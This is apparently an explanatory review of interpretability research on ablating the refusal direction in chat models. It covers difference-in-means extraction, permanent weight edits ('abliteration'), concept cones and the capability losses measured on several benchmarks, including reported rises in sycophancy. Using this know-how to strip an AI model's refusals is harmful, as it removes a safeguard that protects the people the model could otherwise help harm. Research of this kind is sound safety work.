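# Capability loss from removing the refusal direction in language models: what Arditi et al. and later studies found

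## What is the refusal direction, and why might removing it harm a model?

A chat model is a language model trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Developers start with a base model, which only predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and train it further until it answers questions instead of continuing them. Most developers also train it to refuse requests that could lead to harm. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, depends on one direction in each model's internal activations. Removing this refusal direction mostly stopped the models from refusing, while adding it made them refuse even harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

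Removing the refusal direction seemed to do little harm, since most benchmark scores barely changed. How much harm it actually does depends on what else the model used that direction for.

### Activations and directions

A language model represents each token in a text as a vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand long in many models. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

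A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in such a space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a furriness direction. If an activation reaches far along it, the model is representing its input, at that layer, as strongly involving fur. Older evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect concepts to be directions. Most of a network's computation is linear, so a later layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction.

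*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average activation on harmful ones, a method called difference-in-means. The name "refusal direction" describes only its effect. Arditi and colleagues concede that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that people have a word for. They also compared four chat models with their base models and found that harmful requests push activations along this direction in both, even though base models do not refuse. The direction therefore existed before refusal training, which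 apparently linked refusal to it. If it had any function in the base models, that function was something other than refusal, which is one reason to suspect that removing it takes away more than refusals.

### What ablation removes

Directional ablation sets to zero the part of every activation that lies along a chosen direction. Write x for an activation and r for a vector of length 1 that points along the refusal direction. The new activation is

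x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x is the distance that x extends along r. Multiplying r by this distance gives the part of x that lies along r, which the subtraction removes.

In a made-up three-dimensional example, let r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (2, 1, 3). Then r·x = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, so the part of x along r is (1.2, 1.6, 0), and subtracting it gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The third number does not change because r has no component there. The first two change, leaving only their part at right angles to r. A different activation, (5, 5, 3), has a dot product of 7 with r, and ablation also turns it into (0.8, −0.6, 3). The two activations differed only along r, so later layers cannot distinguish them after ablation.

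Arditi and colleagues remove the refusal direction, r, from the model's activations at every layer and every token. Anyone with a model's weights can make the removal permanent by editing them so that no layer's output has a component along r. This edit is popularly called abliteration. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, so damage measured with one also applies to the other.

### Why the damage might be small, and why it might not

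Removing one direction out of 4,096 takes away about 0.02% of the activation space's dimensions, which suggests that the model would lose little capability. Harmless requests also produce activations with little similarity to the refusal direction, so removing it should barely change the activations on an arithmetic problem.

The count is misleading if models store more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and found that the networks use these extra directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a readout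 along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are active on the same input.

Let s be a vector of length 1 for another useful feature, and let c be the cosine of the angle between s and r. Ablating r reduces the signal that a later layer can read along s from 1 to 1 − c². In one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, five features share two dimensions, and their directions form a pentagon. Ablating one feature's direction leaves its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, with about 90% of their signal, and the other two, 144 degrees away, with about 35%.

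By the same formula, the loss is usually much smaller in a large model. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions have a typical c² of about 1/4,096, which is a negligible loss. Superposition therefore predicts much harm from ablating one direction only if useful features overlap with the refusal direction far more than they would by chance, or if many small losses add up. Such overlap seems plausible for related concepts such as danger or illegality, but less obviously so for long division. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks.

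Removing the component along r may disrupt later layers, which were trained on inputs that included it. If ordinary activations tend to have a nonzero value along r, setting that value to zero gives the next layer an input unlike those in its training, and that layer's altered output then feeds into the layer after it. The network may dampen or amplify the disturbance, and only measurement can determine which. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) interprets the losses it measured as a sign of "partial entanglement" between refusal and general capability. Other researchers have found that refusal has several directions, so it may not be one-dimensional.

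Some evidence of side effects comes from a task unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave two chat models and their abliterated versions the same briefing material on 60 Warsaw-listed stocks over 18 weeks, and had each model bet repeatedly on whether a stock would rise or fall. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so there was no refusal to remove. Yet the abliterated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. Stated confidence fell slightly in the first family and rose in the second. No version had any skill at predicting the market, so a test of accuracy would not have detected these changes. The paper is a draft by an independent researcher and covers only two model families, with ready-made edited models from a single supplier.

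### How researchers measure the loss

Most of the evidence does come from counting right answers. Seven benchmarks matter here:

- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and leans heavily on knowledge.
- ARC, which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, consists of grade-school science questions; its Challenge Set keeps only those that two simple algorithms both got wrong.
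- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sets school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic.
- TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception.
- AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which leaves little to guessing.
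- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), two experts answered each one correctly and most non-experts did not.
- BIG-Bench Extra Hard, by Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, covers 23 reasoning tasks, such as finding the first mistake in a faulty solution or tracking partners through a series of swaps.

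These tests differ in how many reasoning steps they require. Cobbe and colleagues observed that a solution soon becomes unrecoverable once it goes wrong. Suppose ablation added a 1% chance at every step of an error that ruins the solution. The model would then lose about 5% of the solutions it would otherwise have completed over five steps, and about 63% over a hundred. Models that check their own work can recover from some errors, so the actual losses would be smaller, but damage too slight to detect on MMLU could still be detectable on AIME.

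A drop in score also needs a unit, because percentage points and relative percentages are easy to confuse. A fall from 50% to 45% is 5 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms.

Two further measures are based directly on the model's predictions rather than its answers to questions. One is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a token given one quarter has a loss of 1.39, so lower is better. Arditi and colleagues computed it on scraped web text, on a set of instructions with answers, and on answers that each unmodified model had written. They added the last because some chat models predict unfamiliar text badly even when unmodified.

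KL divergence measures how much the edited model's next-token predictions differ from the original's, so it can be computed without knowing a correct answer. If the original gives each possible next token a probability p and the edited model gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree. If the original splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens and the edited model splits it 80 to 20, the divergence is about 0.04. Arditi and colleagues measured it only at the start of the reply to a harmless request, so it could miss later errors, such as a proof that begins normally and then goes wrong. Across 56 edited models, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found no correlation between capability change and the KL divergence used to select the edits, but it found a moderate correlation between capability change and KL divergence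 over whole texts. The edits were all selected to have low KL divergence, which may partly explain the lack of correlation with the selection measure.

### Sampling error

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score p on n right-or-wrong questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, the score falls within two standard errors of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

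GSM8K has 1,319 test problems (*MEDIC*, 2024), so a score near 48% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A one-point fall after ablation is little evidence of lost capability by itself. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a single pass at a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and the model's underlying ability could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. For GPQA Diamond, the standard error at the same score is about 3.6 points.

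If two models' errors were independent, the difference between their scores would be more uncertain than either score alone, with a standard error of about 13 points on AIME. But an ablated model and its original answer the same questions, and the same ones are usually hard for both. Miller recommends comparing such models question by question, which cancels the shared part of the error. If their scores across questions had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would fall from 13 points to just under 6. This calculation requires results for each question, which a table of averages does not contain.

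Many models also generate tokens partly at random, so the same model gets different scores on the same test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025). The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points, and scores varied most on the two benchmarks with only 30 and 40 problems. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that one 70-billion-parameter model's scores on AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70% across separate runs.

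Averaging over repeated runs makes a benchmark score much less noisy. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the standard deviation on the 2024 AIME was 1.8 points for averages of 16 runs and 0.7 for averages of 64. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest at least ten runs. But repetition reduces only the randomness in the model's answers, and the score still depends on which 30 problems the examiners happened to set. With enough runs, a researcher can show that an ablated model does worse on those 30 problems, but not how much worse it has become at mathematics in general.

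## How much capability did models lose in the original study?

Most of the losses that Arditi and colleagues measured are small enough to be sampling error. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, covered four Qwen models, three Llama-2 models, and two each from the Llama-3, Gemma and Yi families. They removed the refusal direction from each model's weights, then ran the original and edited versions on six benchmarks. These were MMLU, ARC, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and two tests of everyday common sense, WinoGrande and TinyHellaSwag. WinoGrande questions require working out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, and TinyHellaSwag has 100 questions about how a short description continues.

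The settings came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. In June 2024 the leaderboard did not use chat templates, the markup that separates the user's message from the model's reply, so the models mostly received the questions as plain text to continue. Arditi and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to detect changes in performance rather than measure its absolute level. That is reasonable if ablation does about as much damage in plain text as in conversation. The damage might differ, though, because they found the refusal direction using requests in chat format.

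These results are now a historical baseline. Hugging Face keeps the old ranking in its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*. None of the 13 models was a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* later found larger losses in such models.

### The benchmark scores

Across all 13 models, MMLU fell by about 0.5 percentage points on average and GSM8K by about 0.8. The main text of the study gives scores only for the largest model in each family. Three of the benchmarks are shown here, with the original score first and the change in percentage points in brackets:

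| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 (+0.1) | 32.0 → 31.3 (−0.7) | 47.1 → 44.7 (−2.4) |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 (−1.4) | 65.0 → 65.5 (+0.5) | 55.4 → 51.9 (−3.5) |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 (+0.1) | 53.0 → 54.5 (+1.5) | 52.8 → 51.8 (−1.0) |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 (−0.1) | 91.2 → 90.8 (−0.4) | 61.8 → 59.5 (−2.3) |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 (−0.7) | 75.5 → 76.3 (+0.8) | 56.4 → 55.0 (−1.4) |

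Llama-2 70B scored 1.5 points higher on GSM8K without its refusal direction. The edit is unlikely to have improved its arithmetic, so the gain is a fair indication of how much these scores vary by chance.

The five large models gained an average of 0.3 points on GSM8K, so the eight smaller ones must have lost an average of about 1.5. Qwen 7B accounts for about half of that loss. The other 12 models lost an average of only about 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MMLU.

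The average fall on MMLU is better evidence of a real loss than the average fall on GSM8K, even though it is smaller. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is at most 0.6 points, even if their errors are independent. For the average difference over 13 models, the standard error is less than 0.2 points. The fall of half a point is therefore probably real, though hardly anyone would notice it in use. The same calculation for GSM8K gives a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the fall of 0.8 points is less than twice that.

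Multiple-choice tests may also miss damage. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that removing the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

### Qwen 7B

Qwen 7B's GSM8K score fell by 6.3 percentage points, from 48.1% to 41.8%. It solved about 83 fewer of the 1,319 problems, a relative drop of 13%. Its MMLU score fell by 2.0 points.

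These two drops are hard to explain by chance, even though a few large differences should turn up by chance across 13 models and several benchmarks. Each drop is more than three standard errors, even if the errors of the original and edited models are treated as independent. It is also unlikely that the two largest chance differences would occur in the same model. Arditi et al. treat the drops as statistically significant.

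Arditi et al. name Yi 34B as the other exception. Its MMLU score fell by 1.4 points, which is too much to dismiss as noise, but its GSM8K score rose slightly. If ablation mainly added a small chance of error at each step of a calculation, GSM8K scores should have fallen more than MMLU scores. Qwen 7B fits that pattern but Yi 34B does not, so ablation may have damaged the two models in different ways.

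There is no obvious reason why Qwen 7B was affected and the others were not. The larger Qwen 72B gained 0.8 points on GSM8K. One model is too few to tell whether size, training or an unlucky choice of direction made the difference, but the result shows that the average change does not reliably predict the change in a particular model.

### Why did TruthfulQA fall in every model?

TruthfulQA is the only benchmark on which all 13 models did worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. It has 817 questions, so a one-point fall in a single model could easily be chance. But if each model were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability that all 13 would fall is 1 in 8,192. The models answered the same questions, so their results are not quite independent, but chance is still a poor explanation.

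Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's questions come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, since the categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safety training lowered its TruthfulQA score. This explains why removing refusal might affect the score, but not whether the edited models lost knowledge or only became less likely to contradict a false premise.

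The scoring method makes the second possibility easier to understand. In *what kind of task does TruthfulQA eval?*, a discussion opened by paopao0226, one participant matched the leaderboard's numbers to a version of the test called MC2. In MC2, the model receives a question with several true and several false answers, and its score is the share of the probability that it gives to the true ones. If that share falls from 60% to 55%, the model loses five points on the question, even though it still gives the true answers most of the probability. The score for the whole benchmark can fall this way even if the model still favours the true answers on every question where it did before.

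*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, attributes scores to both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which improves with training after the base model stage. Base models score substantially lower than chat models of similar general capability. Removing the refusal direction undoes part of the effect of that later training, so it could plausibly weaken the truthful orientation without reducing the model's knowledge.

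The wording of answers also affects scores. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length, hedging and number of negations. Without access to the questions, it separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when the count of negations was removed. The project page reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. A model that became slightly less likely to begin with "No" would therefore lose points.

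A change of wording alone could conceivably account for Llama-3 70B's fall of 2.3 points, but the study's largest fall, 5.9 points, seems too large for that. If only the questions whose true answer opens with a negation were affected, and they made up a quarter of the test, scores on those questions would have to fall by about 9 points in the first case and about 24 in the second. The proportions may differ in MC2, because Namjoo and colleagues audited a later version of the test with two answers per question. They also caution that a negative answer is often simply the right one to a question about a misconception.

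Results on the other benchmarks are evidence against a general loss of knowledge. In Gemma 7B, the score on MMLU, a knowledge-heavy test, rose by 0.1 points while TruthfulQA fell by 2.4. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) later suppressed refusal in three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and found a similar pattern. The models became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree uncritically with the user, but their scores on reasoning tests moved by less than 2 points on average. That average includes several methods that hardly suppressed refusal, so it probably understates the effect of the ones that did.

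Models may use different mechanisms to refuse dangerous requests and to correct mistaken ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removed a direction derived from safety refusals and found that models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. If correcting mistaken requests depends only partly on the refusal direction, removing that direction should weaken this behavior without eliminating it, which would be consistent with a drop of a few points on TruthfulQA.

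The models therefore more likely became less inclined to contradict people than lost knowledge, though the scores are not enough to rule out some loss of knowledge about these particular subjects. Contradicting people less would still be a real side effect, because someone who asks a question based on a myth is worse off if the model accepts the myth, even if it could have given the correct answer. Later work with optimised directions found smaller drops, so removing refusal does not have to lower scores this much.

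### Cross-entropy loss

In the same study, cross-entropy loss barely changed on scraped web text or on the set of instructions with answers, but it rose for every model on text that the original model had written.

The last result sounds worse than it is, because the original model has an advantage on its own text that no edited version can match. Let p be the original model's probabilities for the next token and q the edited model's. If the text is a random sample from the original, the edited model's expected loss is

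H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here H(p) is the original model's own expected loss, and KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence between the original and modified models. The divergence is positive unless the two models agree exactly, so any change to the predictions, even an improvement, raises the expected loss.

Suppose the original model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 60% and Sydney 40%, and an edit improves this to 80% and 20%. The expected loss on the original model's answers rises from 0.67 to 0.78, because the edited model gives a lower probability to Sydney, which is still 40% of those answers.

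The rule is less strict if the original model always outputs its most likely token instead of sampling. An edit that gave those same tokens higher probability would then lower the loss. But most changes would still raise it, since the text consists entirely of the original model's most likely tokens. A rise in all 13 models shows that ablation changed their predictions on ordinary answers, but not that the new predictions were worse.

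The flat results on general text have the opposite weakness, because cross-entropy averages over many tokens, most of which have little to do with whether an answer is right. If an edit halved the probability of the correct token at one place in every thousand, the average loss would rise by only about 0.0007. But a thousand-token solution would contain one such place, and a mistake there could ruin it.

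### The directions were chosen partly for low side effects

A model has many candidate refusal directions, because the difference between harmful and harmless requests varies with the layer and token where it is measured. For each model, Arditi and colleagues applied several filters and kept the remaining candidate that best suppressed refusal. One filter limited side effects by discarding any direction whose removal shifted next-token predictions on harmless prompts by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. A change from a 90/10 to a 72/28 probability split between two tokens is a KL divergence of about 0.1.

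The benchmark losses therefore describe directions that passed a test designed to exclude those whose removal would damage the model, not typical refusal directions. This is a sensible way to look for a clean edit, and the study shows that most of these models had at least one direction that could be removed with little loss of capability. The results are much weaker evidence of how far refusal and general capability overlap, since the test may have excluded the candidates with the most overlap before any benchmarks were run.

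Siu and colleagues tried several ways of altering a model's behaviour, with and without the same filter limit of 0.1, and found that removing the limit often more than doubled the side effects. Their figures are averages over five methods, only some of which use ablation. The side effects also include shifts in political opinions and moral judgements as well as lost capability, so the factor of two can't be applied directly to MMLU or GSM8K.

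The filter missed the one large loss, probably because it measures divergence only at the first token of the reply and so can't detect later mistakes. Qwen 7B's direction had a divergence of 0.069, well within the limit and lower than the divergence for some models that lost almost no capability. Any limit strict enough to reject Qwen 7B's direction would also have rejected those models' directions.

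### Limits that the authors state

Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to untested models, especially larger, proprietary and future ones. They also say that their method for finding the refusal direction relies on several heuristics and is probably not the best available. They describe the paper as an "existence proof" of such a direction, not a careful study of how to find it. A better method might find directions that do less damage, so the loss could be smaller than they measured. It could also be larger, given the filter and the lack of long reasoning tasks.

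Arditi et al.'s last caveat applies to this whole part of the study. They say that a chat model's coherence, meaning whether it still works properly, is difficult to measure. They used several different metrics because they consider each one flawed in some way.

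## If refusal is more than one direction, should removal do more damage?

Removing refusal might do more damage if it took up many of a model's several thousand directions instead of one, because removing it completely would also remove anything else the model used those directions for. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (ICML 2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found many directions that control refusal in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. But removing any one of them could be enough to suppress most refusals, and some did less damage than others.

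### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, which changes a vector in small steps to reduce a penalty. They chose the penalty so that ablating the direction would make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse but leave its answers to harmless requests unchanged, and adding the direction would make the model refuse harmless requests. To keep the harmless answers unchanged, they penalised the KL divergence between the ablated and original models over the first few dozen tokens of a harmless answer. A direction found this way is called an optimised direction.

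They also searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A concept cone is the set of directions formed by non-negative combinations of several basis vectors, all of which control the same behaviour. With two perpendicular basis vectors b₁ and b₂, the cone contains every direction

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, where λ₁ ≥ 0 and λ₂ ≥ 0 and they are not both zero.

If b₁ points right and b₂ points up, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.8, −0.6).

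A made-up model shows how different directions can each control the same behaviour. Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (3, 3), and the model refuses whenever the two numbers add up to more than 4. Ablating b₁ leaves (0, 3) and ablating b₂ leaves (3, 0). Both add up to 3, so the model stops refusing in either case. It also stops if we ablate (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.48, −0.36), adding up to 0.12. But ablating (0.8, −0.6), which is outside the cone, leaves (2.52, 3.36), which adds up to 5.88, so the model still refuses.

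Every direction in this cone works, yet the model has only one refusal mechanism, which checks the sum. A cone therefore does not prove that there are several mechanisms. It also does not mean that ablation must remove more, since each successful ablation in the example removes a single dimension.

Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and found more weak ones in cones with more dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit. Larger Qwen models seemed to support higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

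### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

The basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, so it is tempting to treat them as separate. Within one layer they are. If r and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1, then r·v = 0, and ablating v from an activation x does not change how far x extends along r:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

The next layer, however, computes its output from the whole activation. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along r and 2 along v, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. Normally the r component rises to 2. If v has been ablated, the r component stays at 1, half its normal value, even though the ablation removed only the v component.

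Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They then ablated each direction in turn and measured the cosine similarity between the other direction and the model's activations at every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

The same thing could happen to useful features. The formula 1 − c² describes only the activation being edited, where a feature at right angles to the refusal direction loses none of its signal when that direction is ablated. A later layer's computation of the feature might depend on information from the refusal direction, so ablation could still damage the feature.

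Wollschläger and colleagues defined a stricter property, representational independence, to find directions that do not affect each other. Two directions have this property if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer examined. The researchers penalized violations of this condition during their search, so the directions they found satisfy it approximately. They excluded the last tenth of the layers because applying the condition there would have constrained the model's output too much.

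The researchers found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each suppressed refusal better than a random direction did, although the effect weakened as they found more. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together suppressed more refusals than ablating one. This is decent evidence that refusal depends on more than one mechanism, but the mechanisms may not be completely distinct, since all the directions were optimised towards the same target answers.

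These comparisons don't test whether refusal is independent of arithmetic, because each one was between two refusal directions. Two refusal mechanisms that are independent of each other might both overlap with a useful skill, or neither might.

### What did the directions cost?

Wollschläger and colleagues measured four benchmarks before and after ablating a single direction. The table gives the change in percentage points, first for the difference-in-means direction and then for the optimised one:

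| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −8.0 / −4.4 | +0.6 / +0.4 | −0.2 / −1.2 | −0.2 / +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −8.3 / −4.4 | −0.1 / +0.3 | +1.3 / −0.1 | +0.6 / −0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | −4.1 / −1.8 | −1.0 / +2.7 | −2.6 / +0.1 | −1.0 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −3.6 / −2.5 | −1.1 / 0.0 | −1.5 / −0.5 | −0.7 / +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −3.0 / −2.7 | −0.9 / −1.7 | −0.1 / +0.1 | −0.1 / −1.2 |
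| Qwen 2.5 7B | −4.4 / −3.1 | −0.9 / −0.7 | −0.7 / −0.1 | +0.9 / 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −7.5 / −2.9 | −1.5 / −0.4 | −1.2 / −0.3 | −1.4 / −0.6 |

TruthfulQA shows the clearest difference, as it did in the original study. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised one lowered it only to 56.7. Removing the optimised direction lowered the score less in all seven models. The researchers report that it reduced the error by 40% on average, where "error" refers to the points lost through ablation. The reduction ranged from about 10% in Qwen 2.5 3B to about 60% in Qwen 2.5 14B.

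Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered GSM8K scores by 0.7 points on average, and no model lost more than 1.5 points. If the sampling errors before and after ablation were independent, the average loss would be only about one standard error from zero.

The paper's summary of side effects is easy to misread because it gives the size of each change without its sign. With the optimised direction, Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score rose from 63.5 to 66.2, but the summary lists this as 2.7%, which looks like a larger loss than the 1.0% listed for the difference-in-means direction. The summary also omits Qwen 2.5 3B, the one model in which the optimised direction did worse on both GSM8K and ARC. With the signs restored and that model included, both directions lower ARC scores by about 0.3 points on average.

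The MMLU results for the two Gemma models are not very informative, because the models scored only 30.5 and 34.8 before ablation, and guessing among four answers would give 25. The result for Llama 3 8B is much more informative. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered its score from 58.1 to 55.5, a drop of more than four standard errors, while ablating the optimised direction did not lower it.

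### How much of the damage belongs to the direction?

Removing each direction suppressed refusal in Llama 3 8B about equally well, and the researchers optimised one at the layer from which they took the other. If losing refusal inevitably lowered this model's MMLU score by 2.6 points, removing the optimised direction should have lowered it by about as much, but it didn't. So most or all of that loss came from the choice of direction.

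The unavoidable capability loss can be no larger than the loss from the least damaging direction found so far that suppresses refusal. For Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA, that limit is about 4.4 points, down from 8.3. A better search might reduce it further, or part of the remaining loss may be unavoidable if contradicting a false premise and refusing a request share a mechanism.

Another experiment suggests that some capability loss may be unavoidable. In Qwen 2.5 3B, Wollschläger and colleagues gradually increased the penalty for changing harmless answers. At first the benchmark losses shrank and refusal stayed suppressed. Past a certain point, the search stopped finding directions that suppressed refusal well. A small overlap between refusal and harmless behaviour would explain this, but a heavy penalty might also make the search fail without any overlap.

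The penalty doesn't rule out damage either, because it applies only to the first few dozen tokens of an answer. A long calculation can still go wrong after that.

Removing a difference-in-means direction may do unnecessary damage because the direction captures every average difference between the harmful and harmless requests, including differences in subject and style. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, argues that it therefore picks up parts of directions for mathematics, coding and grammar. In one model with 2 billion parameters, the refusal direction's cosine similarity was about −0.22 with a direction for logic and 0.18 with one for coding.

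Those overlaps are much larger than chance would produce, but by the 1 − c² formula, removal would reduce the two features' signals by only about 5% and 3%. The labels are also rough, since Cristofano computed each concept's direction from only 20 to 30 prompts.

Reducing the overlap made the edited models behave more like the originals. In one model, the KL divergence at the first token fell from 2.09 to 0.04. However, this comparison favors the new direction, because the old one would probably have failed the filter that Arditi and colleagues applied. Cristofano also measured how well the models predicted mathematics and code, but only for the originals and the versions edited with the new direction. Editing with the new direction did little damage on these measures, but without results for the old direction, we can't tell whether it damaged mathematics at all.

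*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares ablating the refusal direction with ablating a random direction, a control that shows the effect of losing a dimension with no special connection to refusal. The paper tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions. Ablating the refusal direction changed the score by an average of −0.1 points, and ablating a random direction changed it by +0.1. The only sizeable fall was in Qwen3-32B, which scored 74.7 before ablation, 72.6 without the refusal direction and 74.8 without the random direction. The paper describes this fall as 2.1% of the base score, but it is 2.1 percentage points, or 2.8% of the base score. With so few questions, the fall could be due to chance. On this test, ablating the refusal direction lowered most of the models' scores hardly more than ablating a random one.

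### Removing several directions together

Wollschläger and colleagues report benchmark results only for single directions. When they ablated several at once, they measured only refusal. Their paper therefore does not show whether a more complicated geometry means more damage to reasoning.

Removing more directions could do more damage, but the total has to be measured. If removing any one of five directions lowered a model's MMLU score by half a point and the losses added up, removing all five would lower it by 2.5 points. The total might be smaller because the losses overlap, or larger because one ablation makes the next more harmful.

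Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, measured the capability loss from removing up to five refusal directions in Qwen models. MMLU scores were mostly stable in the larger models, and Qwen 3 8B kept its score even after several directions were removed. Qwen 3 14B did worse, and Winninger cannot yet explain why.

The drop in Qwen 3 14B is odd because the model still refused most harmful requests, so losing refusal can hardly explain the damage. The edit may have removed something else. The stable results also need some caution, because Winninger removed the additional directions only in part, to limit side effects, and used models compressed to fit on a laptop. Removing five directions completely might do more damage.

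### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are merely incomplete or impossible. Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that many of these directions differed considerably. In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosine similarities between them were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. The directions for five kinds of refusal on safety or policy grounds were more alike, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.92, while the direction for incomplete requests was almost perpendicular to the one for harmless requests that only sound dangerous. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also found low similarity between refusal directions taken from prompts and those taken from reasoning text.

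Yet most of the 11 directions had almost the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations, which is called steering. Strong steering with any of ten directions made all three models refuse at least 85% of both harmful and harmless requests. The eleventh, for incomplete requests, did the same in Gemma 2 9B but made Llama 3 8B refuse only about two thirds of requests and Qwen 7B about half. The directions differed more at moderate strength, and the safety directions took effect at lower strengths than the others.

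The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. In a small test, steering Gemma 2 9B with the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made every refusal refer to the model's own limitations. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B, which gave safety reasons about half the time. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that parts of Gemma 2 9B's refusal direction also affect how it refuses. Ablating one of them often replaced a formal refusal with a change of subject rather than an answer.

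That paper also gives a reason to suspect side effects. In an early layer, one of those parts was associated mainly with features for procedures, such as step-by-step guides and do-it-yourself projects. By a late layer, it was associated with apologies and warnings. People ask for step-by-step guides to many harmless things, so ablating this part at every layer might affect more than refusals.

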